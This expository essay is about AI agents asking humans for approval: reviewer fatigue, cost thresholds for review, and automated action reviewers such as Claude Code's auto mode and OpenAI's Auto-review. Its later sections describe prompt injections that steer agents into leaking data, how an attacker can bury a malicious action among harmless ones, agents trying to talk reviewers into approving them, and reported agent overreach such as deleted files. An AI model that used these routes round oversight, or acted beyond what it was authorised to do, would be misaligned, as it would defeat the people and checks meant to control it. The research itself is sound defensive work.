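*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured how quickly an answer loses its value. The researchers removed details from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied them at different points in the run. The effect was clearest in short tasks that used several tools. When the missing detail concerned the goal, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time without it and 80% of the time with it from the start. The success rate was 78% when the detail arrived 10% of the way through the run and 50% when it arrived 30% of the way through. After the 70% mark, supplying it no longer helped. Missing inputs, such as which data source to use, mattered less, and the benefit of supplying them was also gone by the 70% mark.

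Late answers were more useful in code repair. Agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. On simulated office tasks, the agents failed so often that the timing of goal information made no reliable difference. How long an answer stays useful probably depends on how much work relies on the missing detail and how easily the agent can redo that work.

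When the researchers let three models decide when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three, but a company can easily record when its own agent first asks.

Checks during the work limit how much the agent has to redo. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise simulated agents on tasks of 8 to 16 steps, such as shopping and image editing. Their method adds a check where it is likely to save more time in finding an error and redoing the steps after it than the check itself takes. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with these checks and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end. The saving was about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, while tasks with late errors took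 4.5% longer. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so the checks would save less time with a more reliable agent.

Checking afterwards is enough if someone can notice and undo a mistake before it does harm. For medium-risk actions, AWS recommends that the agent proceed and notify the operator. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls its models make for outside developers are irreversible. It also reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions to watching the work, although the data don't show whether they caught the mistakes that mattered.

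Asking once about a plan replaces many small interruptions with one larger one, when changes are still easy to make. *Waypoint* (2026), which describes a system for approving coding plans, warns that an approval doesn't show how carefully the person read the plan. A list of steps also doesn't show which steps rest on guesses, and some developers, to reduce the code they have to review, assume that the agent followed the plan. A plan should therefore mark its guesses, and the software should compare the agent's actions with the plan and ask again if they differ.

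A plan can settle only the questions the agent can ask at the start. When Anthropic classified the reasons Claude Code stops, 35% of stops were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague request. Many of those questions could have been part of a plan. Another 21% of stops were to gather test results or diagnostic information, which often doesn't exist until the work is under way.

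## How reviewers lose attention as requests pile up

The 0.5% threshold in the payments example assumes that the reviewer stops every harmful payment. In practice reviewers miss some, and they may miss more as requests pile up, an effect called alert fatigue (or approval fatigue when the requests come from agents). It has been studied most in hospitals, where software warns clinicians when they prescribe drugs that may interact dangerously.

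### Drug alerts in hospitals

A clinician who gets a drug-interaction alert can cancel the prescription or override the alert. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

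A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians have stopped paying attention, because many alerts don't matter for the particular patient. Estimates of how many overrides were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. The reasons clinicians gave for overriding were little help, since someone who types "Will monitor" may or may not have read the alert.

*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure of alert fatigue. It recommends looking for appropriate responses to fall well below an established baseline and stay there. It also argues that if clinicians override every type of alert equally often, they have probably stopped reading them. If they wrongly override one type in particular, that type may be badly designed, and cutting the total number of alerts may not help.

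*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested what makes clinicians less responsive to alerts. The study covered 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, who received 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, over three and a half years. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. More than a quarter of the reminders were repeats, which the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. For each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, clinicians were 10% less likely to accept reminders.

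But clinicians with more patients were no less responsive, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. These results compare different clinicians, and those who get more reminders also tend to have sicker patients, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the results suggest that repeated requests are an obvious thing to cut, because asking a reviewer again about something they have already settled uses up their attention and gives the agent no new information.

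Alerts can be useful even if clinicians override most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, found that alerts improved prescribing in eight of 13 randomised trials. The evidence that patients benefit is weaker. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts had a modest effect on prescribing but did not significantly reduce harmful interactions.

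### What happens when hospitals cut the alerts

A hospital in Baltimore turned off its alerts for drug interactions of intermediate severity and kept those for severe interactions. The share of medication orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, but the alert acceptance rate rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%, according to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019).

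Among orders with a single alert, clinicians accepted 2.1% of interaction alerts before the change and 3.9% afterwards. Severe alerts may warrant acceptance more often, so the higher rate doesn't show that clinicians read more carefully. Accepted interaction alerts fell from 398 to 175, which suggests that the hospital lost some useful alerts along with the useless ones. The hospital had also hoped that clinicians would pay more attention to other alerts, but they accepted the same share of duplicate-drug alerts as before (7.7%) and a smaller share of allergy alerts (17.9%, down from 21.4%).

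Sorting alerts into tiers by severity may work better. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates* compares a site that did this with one that did not. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the tiered site and 34% at the other, but the tiered site's software did not let clinicians override those alerts. In the next tier, which is a fairer comparison, the rates were 29% and 11%. The two sites may also have differed in other ways.

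A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units provides stronger evidence. It introduced software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations, and patients received 12% fewer of these combinations. But four of the nine units had no interaction alerts beforehand, so the software increased the number of alerts there.

Cutting requests therefore saves time but doesn't automatically make people read the rest. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, people who saw ten prompts approved slightly more of the overreach than those who saw 18, although even 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

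### Why mostly harmless requests teach people to approve

A clerk who approved all 1,000 payments without reading them would be right 99.3% of the time. At four minutes per review, a clerk who checks only payments to new payees finds a harmful one about every 13 minutes. Finding one takes more than two hours among unusual payments and about 67 hours among routine ones. Clerks who are never told about the harmful payments that got through can't see that skimming works worse than careful reading.

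People are also more likely to overlook things that are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images for a target missed it 7% of the time when half of the images contained it, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which even trained radiologists and airport screeners showed the effect, and others in which attempts to reduce it had little success.

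Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. An older explanation is that people become biased towards answering "absent" when targets are rare. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* instead attributes the misses to people's minds wandering more. Breaks might help a reviewer whose mind wanders, but a rested reviewer who expects every payment to be fine may still approve them all.

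Hiring more people solves only part of the problem, because it reduces each person's workload but leaves harmful payments just as rare. If ten clerks shared the 1,000 payments, each would review 100, the same number as a single clerk who sees only unusual payments and payments to new payees. But about one in 150 of the ten clerks' payments would be harmful, compared with about one in 18 of the single clerk's.

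### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

In an August 2026 article, Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It recorded whether the tester approved the command but never ran it.

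Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) rejected it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early on, when they had seen few prompts. Most of them may never have thought the prompts needed reading. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were also the fastest clickers, the fall would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

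The testers weren't working on their own code, so a deleted file wouldn't have affected them, which probably made them less careful. They also had less reason to know which commands were normal for that project. People who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, though. Anthropic published the result, like its figures on "always allow" rules, to argue for auto mode, whose automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for a developer guarding a live database. But a company needs some evidence to assume that its own reviewers catch nearly everything.

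People describe their own habits more favorably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners who use agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

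### What approval rates can show

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the low rejection rate for prompts as a sign that many users approve them without reading.

The approval rate alone can't show this, because a perfect reviewer of the 1,000 payments would approve 99.3% of them. The contrast with plans is more informative, since it shows that the same users are willing to say no. But a plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject it over any one of them. If a user independently objects to 3% of steps, they will object to at least one step in 39% of 16-step plans. They could therefore reject plans more often than single actions while reviewing both equally carefully. People also reject plans because they would prefer a different approach, which has little to do with danger.

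Changes in approval rates over time are better evidence, although they too have more than one explanation. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents submitted to public software projects. They divided each person's reviews into ten stages, from earliest to latest.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
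|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The changes did not get smaller over the period, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. Comments declined most among the reviewers who became more approving. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best.

Justified trust could produce much of the same pattern. The agents received updates during the study, and a reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality, so they could not rule this out. Distinguishing justified trust from lost attention requires knowing how many bad changes the reviewers approved, which the tester study measured for commands.

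### The threshold when the reviewer misses things

Let *r* be the reviewer's catch rate. If the agent asks, the company pays for the review and still bears the harm that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is

*c* + (1 − *r*) × *p* × *H*.

If the agent acts, the expected cost is *p* × *H* as before. Asking is cheaper when

*r* × *p* × *H* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*r* × *H*).

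If a reviewer catches only half of the harmful payments, the threshold therefore doubles. The table applies the formula to the payments example, where a review costs $5 and a harmful payment does $1,000 of harm. The catch rates of 17%, 13.6% and 5% come from Anthropic's testers, who judged commands rather than payments, so the rates are only illustrative.

| Catch rate | Threshold | Payments worth asking about |
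|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | New payees and unusual payments |
| 80% | 0.6% | New payees and unusual payments |
| 17% | 2.9% | New payees and (barely) unusual payments |
| 13.6% | 3.7% | New payees |
| 5% | 10% | New payees |

At a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewing an unusual payment costs $5 and prevents $4.08 of expected harm. Payments to new payees are still worth reviewing, because each review prevents $40.80.

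Unusual payments are still unsafe to make without review, because the company loses an average of $30 on each one. But this particular review is a waste of money, and the company should look for a better one. If spending $10 on each review raised the catch rate to 80%, the threshold would be 1.25% and unusual payments would be worth reviewing again.

### When asking more catches less

The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, but it may depend on how often the agent asks for approval. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of harmful payments at 100 requests a day and 15% at 1,000.

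| Payments the agent asks about | Harmful payments stopped per day | Cost of reviews | Cost of harm | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | $6,600 | $6,600 |
| New payees and unusual payments | 4.6 | $500 | $2,040 | $2,540 |
| All | 1.0 | $5,000 | $5,610 | $10,610 |

A reviewer who is asked about all 1,000 payments sees every harmful one but stops fewer than a quarter as many as when asked about only 100. Asking about everything costs $4,010 a day more than never asking. At these prices, reviewing every payment would beat reviewing none only if the catch rate stayed above 76%.

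Each request thus has a cost beyond the reviewer's time, because it makes the reviewer worse at checking all the others. If the catch rate falls linearly between the two points, each extra request lowers it by about 0.07 percentage points. The first 100 requests contain $5,700 of expected harm, so one more request lets about $4.10 more of it through. Adding this to the $5 cost of a review raises the threshold from 0.6% to about 1.1%.

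Emre Turan simulated this effect in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions that a coding agent might take. A language model and a set of fixed rules gave each action a risk score, and the agent asked the reviewer about every action that scored above a threshold. The simulated reviewer was perfect up to its capacity, a set number of requests. After that, its catch rate fell by two percentage points with each request until it reached a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the rate reached 20% after 65 requests.

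| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that ran at that share | Dangerous actions that ran when the agent asked about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, asking about everything was less safe than asking about roughly two thirds of the actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to people's behaviour, and he acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. He also labelled the actions himself, rating two thirds of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. The simulation therefore shows that the safest rate of asking can be below 100%, but a company can't take its own rate from the table.

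The result also depends on the order of requests. In this model, each request makes the reviewer worse only at judging later ones. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding harmless ones at the end would take up time but wouldn't cause the reviewer to miss any additional dangerous actions. Sorting requests by risk is therefore an easy precaution when actions can wait, as most payments can, but it isn't possible for a coding agent that stops at each prompt, because no queue forms.

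An attacker can exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated this with a capacity of 25. When the agent asked about 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it asked about only 26%, the attack didn't succeed until the attacker had added about 100. A less cautious threshold can therefore be harder to attack, although a persistent attacker eventually succeeds either way. A company could also limit how many requests any one supplier's invoices can trigger in a day, and treat a sudden surge as itself suspicious.

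### Prompts that show the effect of an action

Some prompts are hard to judge even when the reviewer is paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to run an ordinary command to build a program. One of the program's components contains malicious code that reads the user's private login key and changes their settings. The prompt shows only the build command, so a careful reviewer would probably still approve it.

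In other cases, the danger comes from earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

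The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which violated the user's instructions. Each person saw one of four designs. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth gave the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for instance that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows.

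| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| With combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further. The adjusted result was 7.9 percentage points better than with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Stating the combined effect did save about five seconds per decision. With each design, people still approved seven of the 30 hardest cases, in which the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

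The better prompt takes twice as long as the short description, so it is worth using only where it prevents enough harm. If the payments clerk improved as much as these volunteers did, the higher catch rate would prevent about $9.25 of expected harm for an unusual payment. The extra 17 seconds would cost $0.35 at $75 an hour, and the increase in legitimate payments wrongly refused, at $50 each, would cost about $2.80. For a routine payment, the better prompt would prevent only $0.31 of harm and cost more than $3.

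Catch rates would probably be lower in everyday use, because half of the requests in the experiment were harmful and nobody made more than 12 scored decisions. The experiment shows that people judge better when they can see what an action will do, but not whether they would keep reading after 50 prompts.

A prompt should also make clear whether someone can undo the action. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of agents damaging or leaking files. Among the reports with a known outcome, 40% involved irreparable harm and 31% involved harm that was easy to fix. A reviewer who can't tell these apart has to give both the same attention. Based on their interviews and survey, Salerno and colleagues also recommend making reversibility clearer, but they did not test whether this leads to better decisions.

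In the design by Hossain and colleagues, the prompt relies on a separate monitor rather than the agent's own description. The monitor records what each tool did and which files were used to produce others. It also reports when evidence is missing, so that the reviewer doesn't take the absence of evidence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Making actions reversible can remove the need for a prompt. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect the effects of each command and undo its mistakes. The user still gets a prompt before the agent reads sensitive files, because a leaked password can't be taken back. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, but they interrupted users less often with it. On 11 tasks with hidden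 destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the temporary area, where the user could still reject them.

The user then makes one large decision at the end instead of many small ones along the way. The tests did not measure how carefully people make that decision, and someone who accepts all the changes without looking loses the protection. The payments company could similarly hold the day's payments until the evening and show the clerk one list, with the riskiest at the top.

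Grouping also helps when several requests depend on the same fact. Suppose the 90 unusual payments go to 30 suppliers, three to each, and the clerk can check a supplier's three payments together for $8 instead of $15. The clerk then gets 30 requests, each with $90 of expected harm. A review is worthwhile at any catch rate above 9%, compared with 17% when the clerk checks each payment separately. But one careless click then lets three payments through, and a fraudster might slip a false invoice in among real ones. A group should therefore contain only payments that one check can settle, such as those to the same bank account.

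Past approvals are a less reliable basis for reducing requests. If a clerk has approved 20 payments to a supplier, the software could infer that the clerk trusts the supplier, but the clerk may have stopped reading after the third. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. The software can still propose a standing permission, but the clerk should have to confirm it separately.

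Telling people about the dangers seems to do little. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 73% of developers knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, but this knowledge was not associated with more careful approval. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

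Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and slowing them down at important moments. These proposals are reasonable, but rotation can only restore the attention reviewers had at the start. For Anthropic's testers, that would have meant a catch rate of about 17%.

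## Putting an automated reviewer between the agent and the person

A second AI model can check an agent's actions without getting tired. When Anthropic gave auto mode's reviewer the same dangerous commands it gave paid testers, the share the reviewer blocked stayed flat however long the session had run. But an automated reviewer has only the information its designers give it, and it often has to infer from a few short messages what the user has permitted.

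### How auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code's auto mode first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It then allows read-only actions, along with edits to most files inside the project. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, goes to a separate model called the classifier. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and now uses Sonnet 5 by default, according to Anthropic's documentation.

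The classifier works in two stages. The first is fast, gives a one-word answer, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, a slower stage receives the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions never reach the slower stage, which reduces the compute needed.

The classifier's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or switching off logging. They also require it to judge what a command would really do, so if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier has to assess the program.

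According to Anthropic's configuration guide, users cannot override a few of the blocks. A standing exception in the settings or a message that describes the exact action will override the others.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployments until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent believes the review is over. The classifier rereads the conversation at every check, so the limit can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that has to hold.

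### Why the reviewer doesn't read the agent's explanation

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own text because the agent could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly approved the action. Claude Code also removes tool output, which can contain prompt injections (instructions planted in a file or web page to hijack the agent). A separate check scans tool output for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

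Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When it also read the agent's text and the tool output, it caught fewer overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Hiding the tool output removes evidence the classifier may need. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up. Yang and colleagues measured the effect with nine models and the same checking procedure, based on Qwen Code's. When the user had stated whose jobs the agent could cancel, reviewers without tool output missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, because the job owner's name often appeared only in an earlier search result. With the output,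 they missed 4%. When the user had stated no limits, the output didn't reduce misses overall.

An automated reviewer, like a person, can miss a command's effect when reading only its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access and shows the reviewer what changed. Caper keeps the changes if the reviewer approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state.

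Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command damaged a protected file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. Auto mode, with GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier instead of Anthropic's model, left damage in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. When Caper replaced the classifier and used GPT-5.6 Luna as its reviewer, the figure was 6.9%.

Showing the reviewer the actual effects mainly reduced false alarms. In a version outside Claude Code, a reviewer that had to predict the effects from the code also prevented most of the damage, but it blocked 62% of the harmless twins, compared with 1% for a reviewer that saw the effects. The rehearsal added about half a second to each approved command. It works only for changes that the software can undo, so it would suit a coding agent better than a payments agent.

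Anthropic has since given its classifier some facts that don't come from the agent. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks for unsaved work and tells the classifier what it found. It also checks whether code is being sent to a public or private destination. These checks supply some of the information the classifier lacked without letting the agent try to persuade it.

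### The launch error rates

Anthropic tested the launch version on three sets of actions: harmless actions, overeager actions and synthetic data leaks. The harmless and overeager actions came from its employees' real sessions. An employee had refused each overeager action, or someone had flagged it afterwards.

| | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
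| Misses (52 real overeager actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses (1,000 synthetic data leaks) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage reviews only the actions the fast stage has flagged. It can clear false alarms, but it can't catch anything the fast stage let through, so adding it can't reduce misses and may add some by clearing dangerous actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous.

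| | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Dangerous actions that run | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Share of blocked actions that are dangerous | 1% | 17% |

The slower stage removes about 809 false alarms and lets one more dangerous action through. That is a good trade unless a dangerous action costs more than about 780 times as much as a false alarm, or about $3,900 if a false alarm costs $5. Most mishaps on a programmer's own machine probably cost less than that, but deleting a live customer database costs far more. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

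The miss rate is also uncertain. The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

### Mistaking a vague request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which the user had never mentioned. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Auto mode's strict default gives little protection if the reviewer accepts almost any related remark as a reason to override it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed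 its drawbacks.

Vague requests make this much worse. In the first independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 128 deliberately ambiguous maintenance requests through an early version of auto mode, which let through 81% of the unauthorised actions. Some were file edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't review. But it also allowed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did review, and blocked 32% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose requests where permitted and forbidden targets were easy to confuse.

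When Yang and colleagues tested a later version on the same requests, its classifier blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the permitted ones, a difference that could be due to chance. On requests like these, a block is weak evidence that the user would have objected.

### Later tests of auto mode

Anthropic's August 2026 article on auto mode reports a study in which paid testers had rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. Using the testers as a second check would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

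Anthropic analysed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval.

Unlike the tester study, this evidence comes from real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing safer tasks. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag. If those systems flagged more minor problems in auto mode sessions, the share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode prevented no harm.

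Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Of these, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on unseen attacks is more useful because Anthropic could have tuned the classifier to the attacks Apollo had shared.

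Auto mode began as a research preview for teams, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. By late November 2026, it was the default on every plan in recent versions of Claude Code for the terminal and the VS Code editor. Organisations with Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode, as do runs with no user present.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in a permitted area and run commands without network access. Auto-review checks an action only when the agent asks to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as a second Codex agent. The reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up itself, although it rarely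 does.

This reviewer can trace a job number to its owner, but it can also be exposed to persuasive or hostile text. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's own testers found ways to mislead the reviewer.

According to OpenAI's (2026) account of how it uses Codex internally, auto-review approves low-risk actions, and also high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough. A low-risk action can therefore run even when permission is unclear, so the rule is closer to a threshold on expected harm than to a strict default. If a review times out, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

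Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the system with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have required a prompt under manual approval, but auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

In a separate sample, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% may not all be false alarms, since users sometimes approve things they shouldn't. Auto-review also caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories of attack. The prompt injection figure falls to 90.2% when it includes attacks that delete or tamper with data, although Trębacz and colleagues considered many of those missed attacks too minor to block.

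OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures don't show which reviewer is better, because the companies tested on different kinds of cases. OpenAI's reviewer had a miss rate of 9.7% on synthetic cases. Anthropic's auto mode had a miss rate of 17% on real cases and 5.7% on synthetic data leaks.

Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without a reviewer, the rates were 0.09% for recent Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test shows very little about auto mode because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without a reviewer. Auto-review reduced successful attacks by about 70%. OpenAI released a newer version shortly before Anthropic published these results.

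Users can turn off both the sandbox and the reviewer. After reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said that this happened most often when people gave Codex full access without either protection (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Handing the task to a stronger model

An agent that can't do a task can pass it to a stronger model instead of a person. Wang and colleagues tested this with LEASH, the system that compares a small model's internal activity with its past failures. When they used that activity to choose which 64% of tasks to pass to Claude Opus 5, the success rate was 73.7%, compared with 61.7% when they chose the same share at random.

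After the handover to Opus, the small model still worked out every three steps what it would have done next. If its internal activity then resembled its activity during past failures, the system discarded Opus's next action and told Opus to reconsider with more reasoning. The success rate was 67.9% without this check, but the researchers caution that they haven't isolated its effect.

A high chance of failure isn't always a good reason to hand a task to a stronger model. Suppose the small model has a 20% chance of completing one task and the stronger model has 25%. On another task, their chances are 50% and 90%. The small model is more likely to fail at the first task, but handing that task over raises the chance of success by only 5 percentage points, compared with 40 for the second. LEASH estimates only the small model's risk of failure, so it could hand over the first task when the second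 would benefit more.

Developers can also let the cheaper model run the task and consult the stronger one only about key decisions. *Claude Code Codex and Agentic Coding 7* reports that Anthropic offers this option.

However, a stronger model can't substitute for permission the person hasn't given. Yang and colleagues replaced each product's reviewer with a stronger model from the same company and resubmitted the same out-of-scope actions. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the slower stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

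### What happens after a block

Like Claude Code, Codex tells the agent why an action was blocked and instructs it to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. Codex also tells it to stop and ask the user if there is no safer alternative. If every block interrupted the user, the 40 false alarms in the earlier example would become 40 prompts. Instead, most of them only require the agent to try once more.

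An agent can find a safe alternative more easily when the reviewer explains why it blocked a command. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, a command to update a database also deleted three of its tables. Caper reported that the database had shrunk, and the reviewer blocked the command because data appeared to be lost and there was no backup. The agent then made a backup, ran only the update and finished the task with the tables intact. Auto mode often gives the agent only the name of the rule it broke, such as "Data Exfiltration", which is less helpful.

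Claude Code asks the user after 20 blocks in a session or three in a row. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, harmless actions alone would reach the 20-block limit after about 5,000 reviews. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three harmless actions in a row all being blocked would be about one in 16 million. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest either that the agent keeps attempting something it shouldn't, or that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. Anthropic's documentation gives missing information as the usual cause.

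Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer still checks it and can deny it again.

At launch, Claude Code ended the run if it reached either limit with no user present to ask. Now it leaves the action blocked and carries on with the rest of the task.

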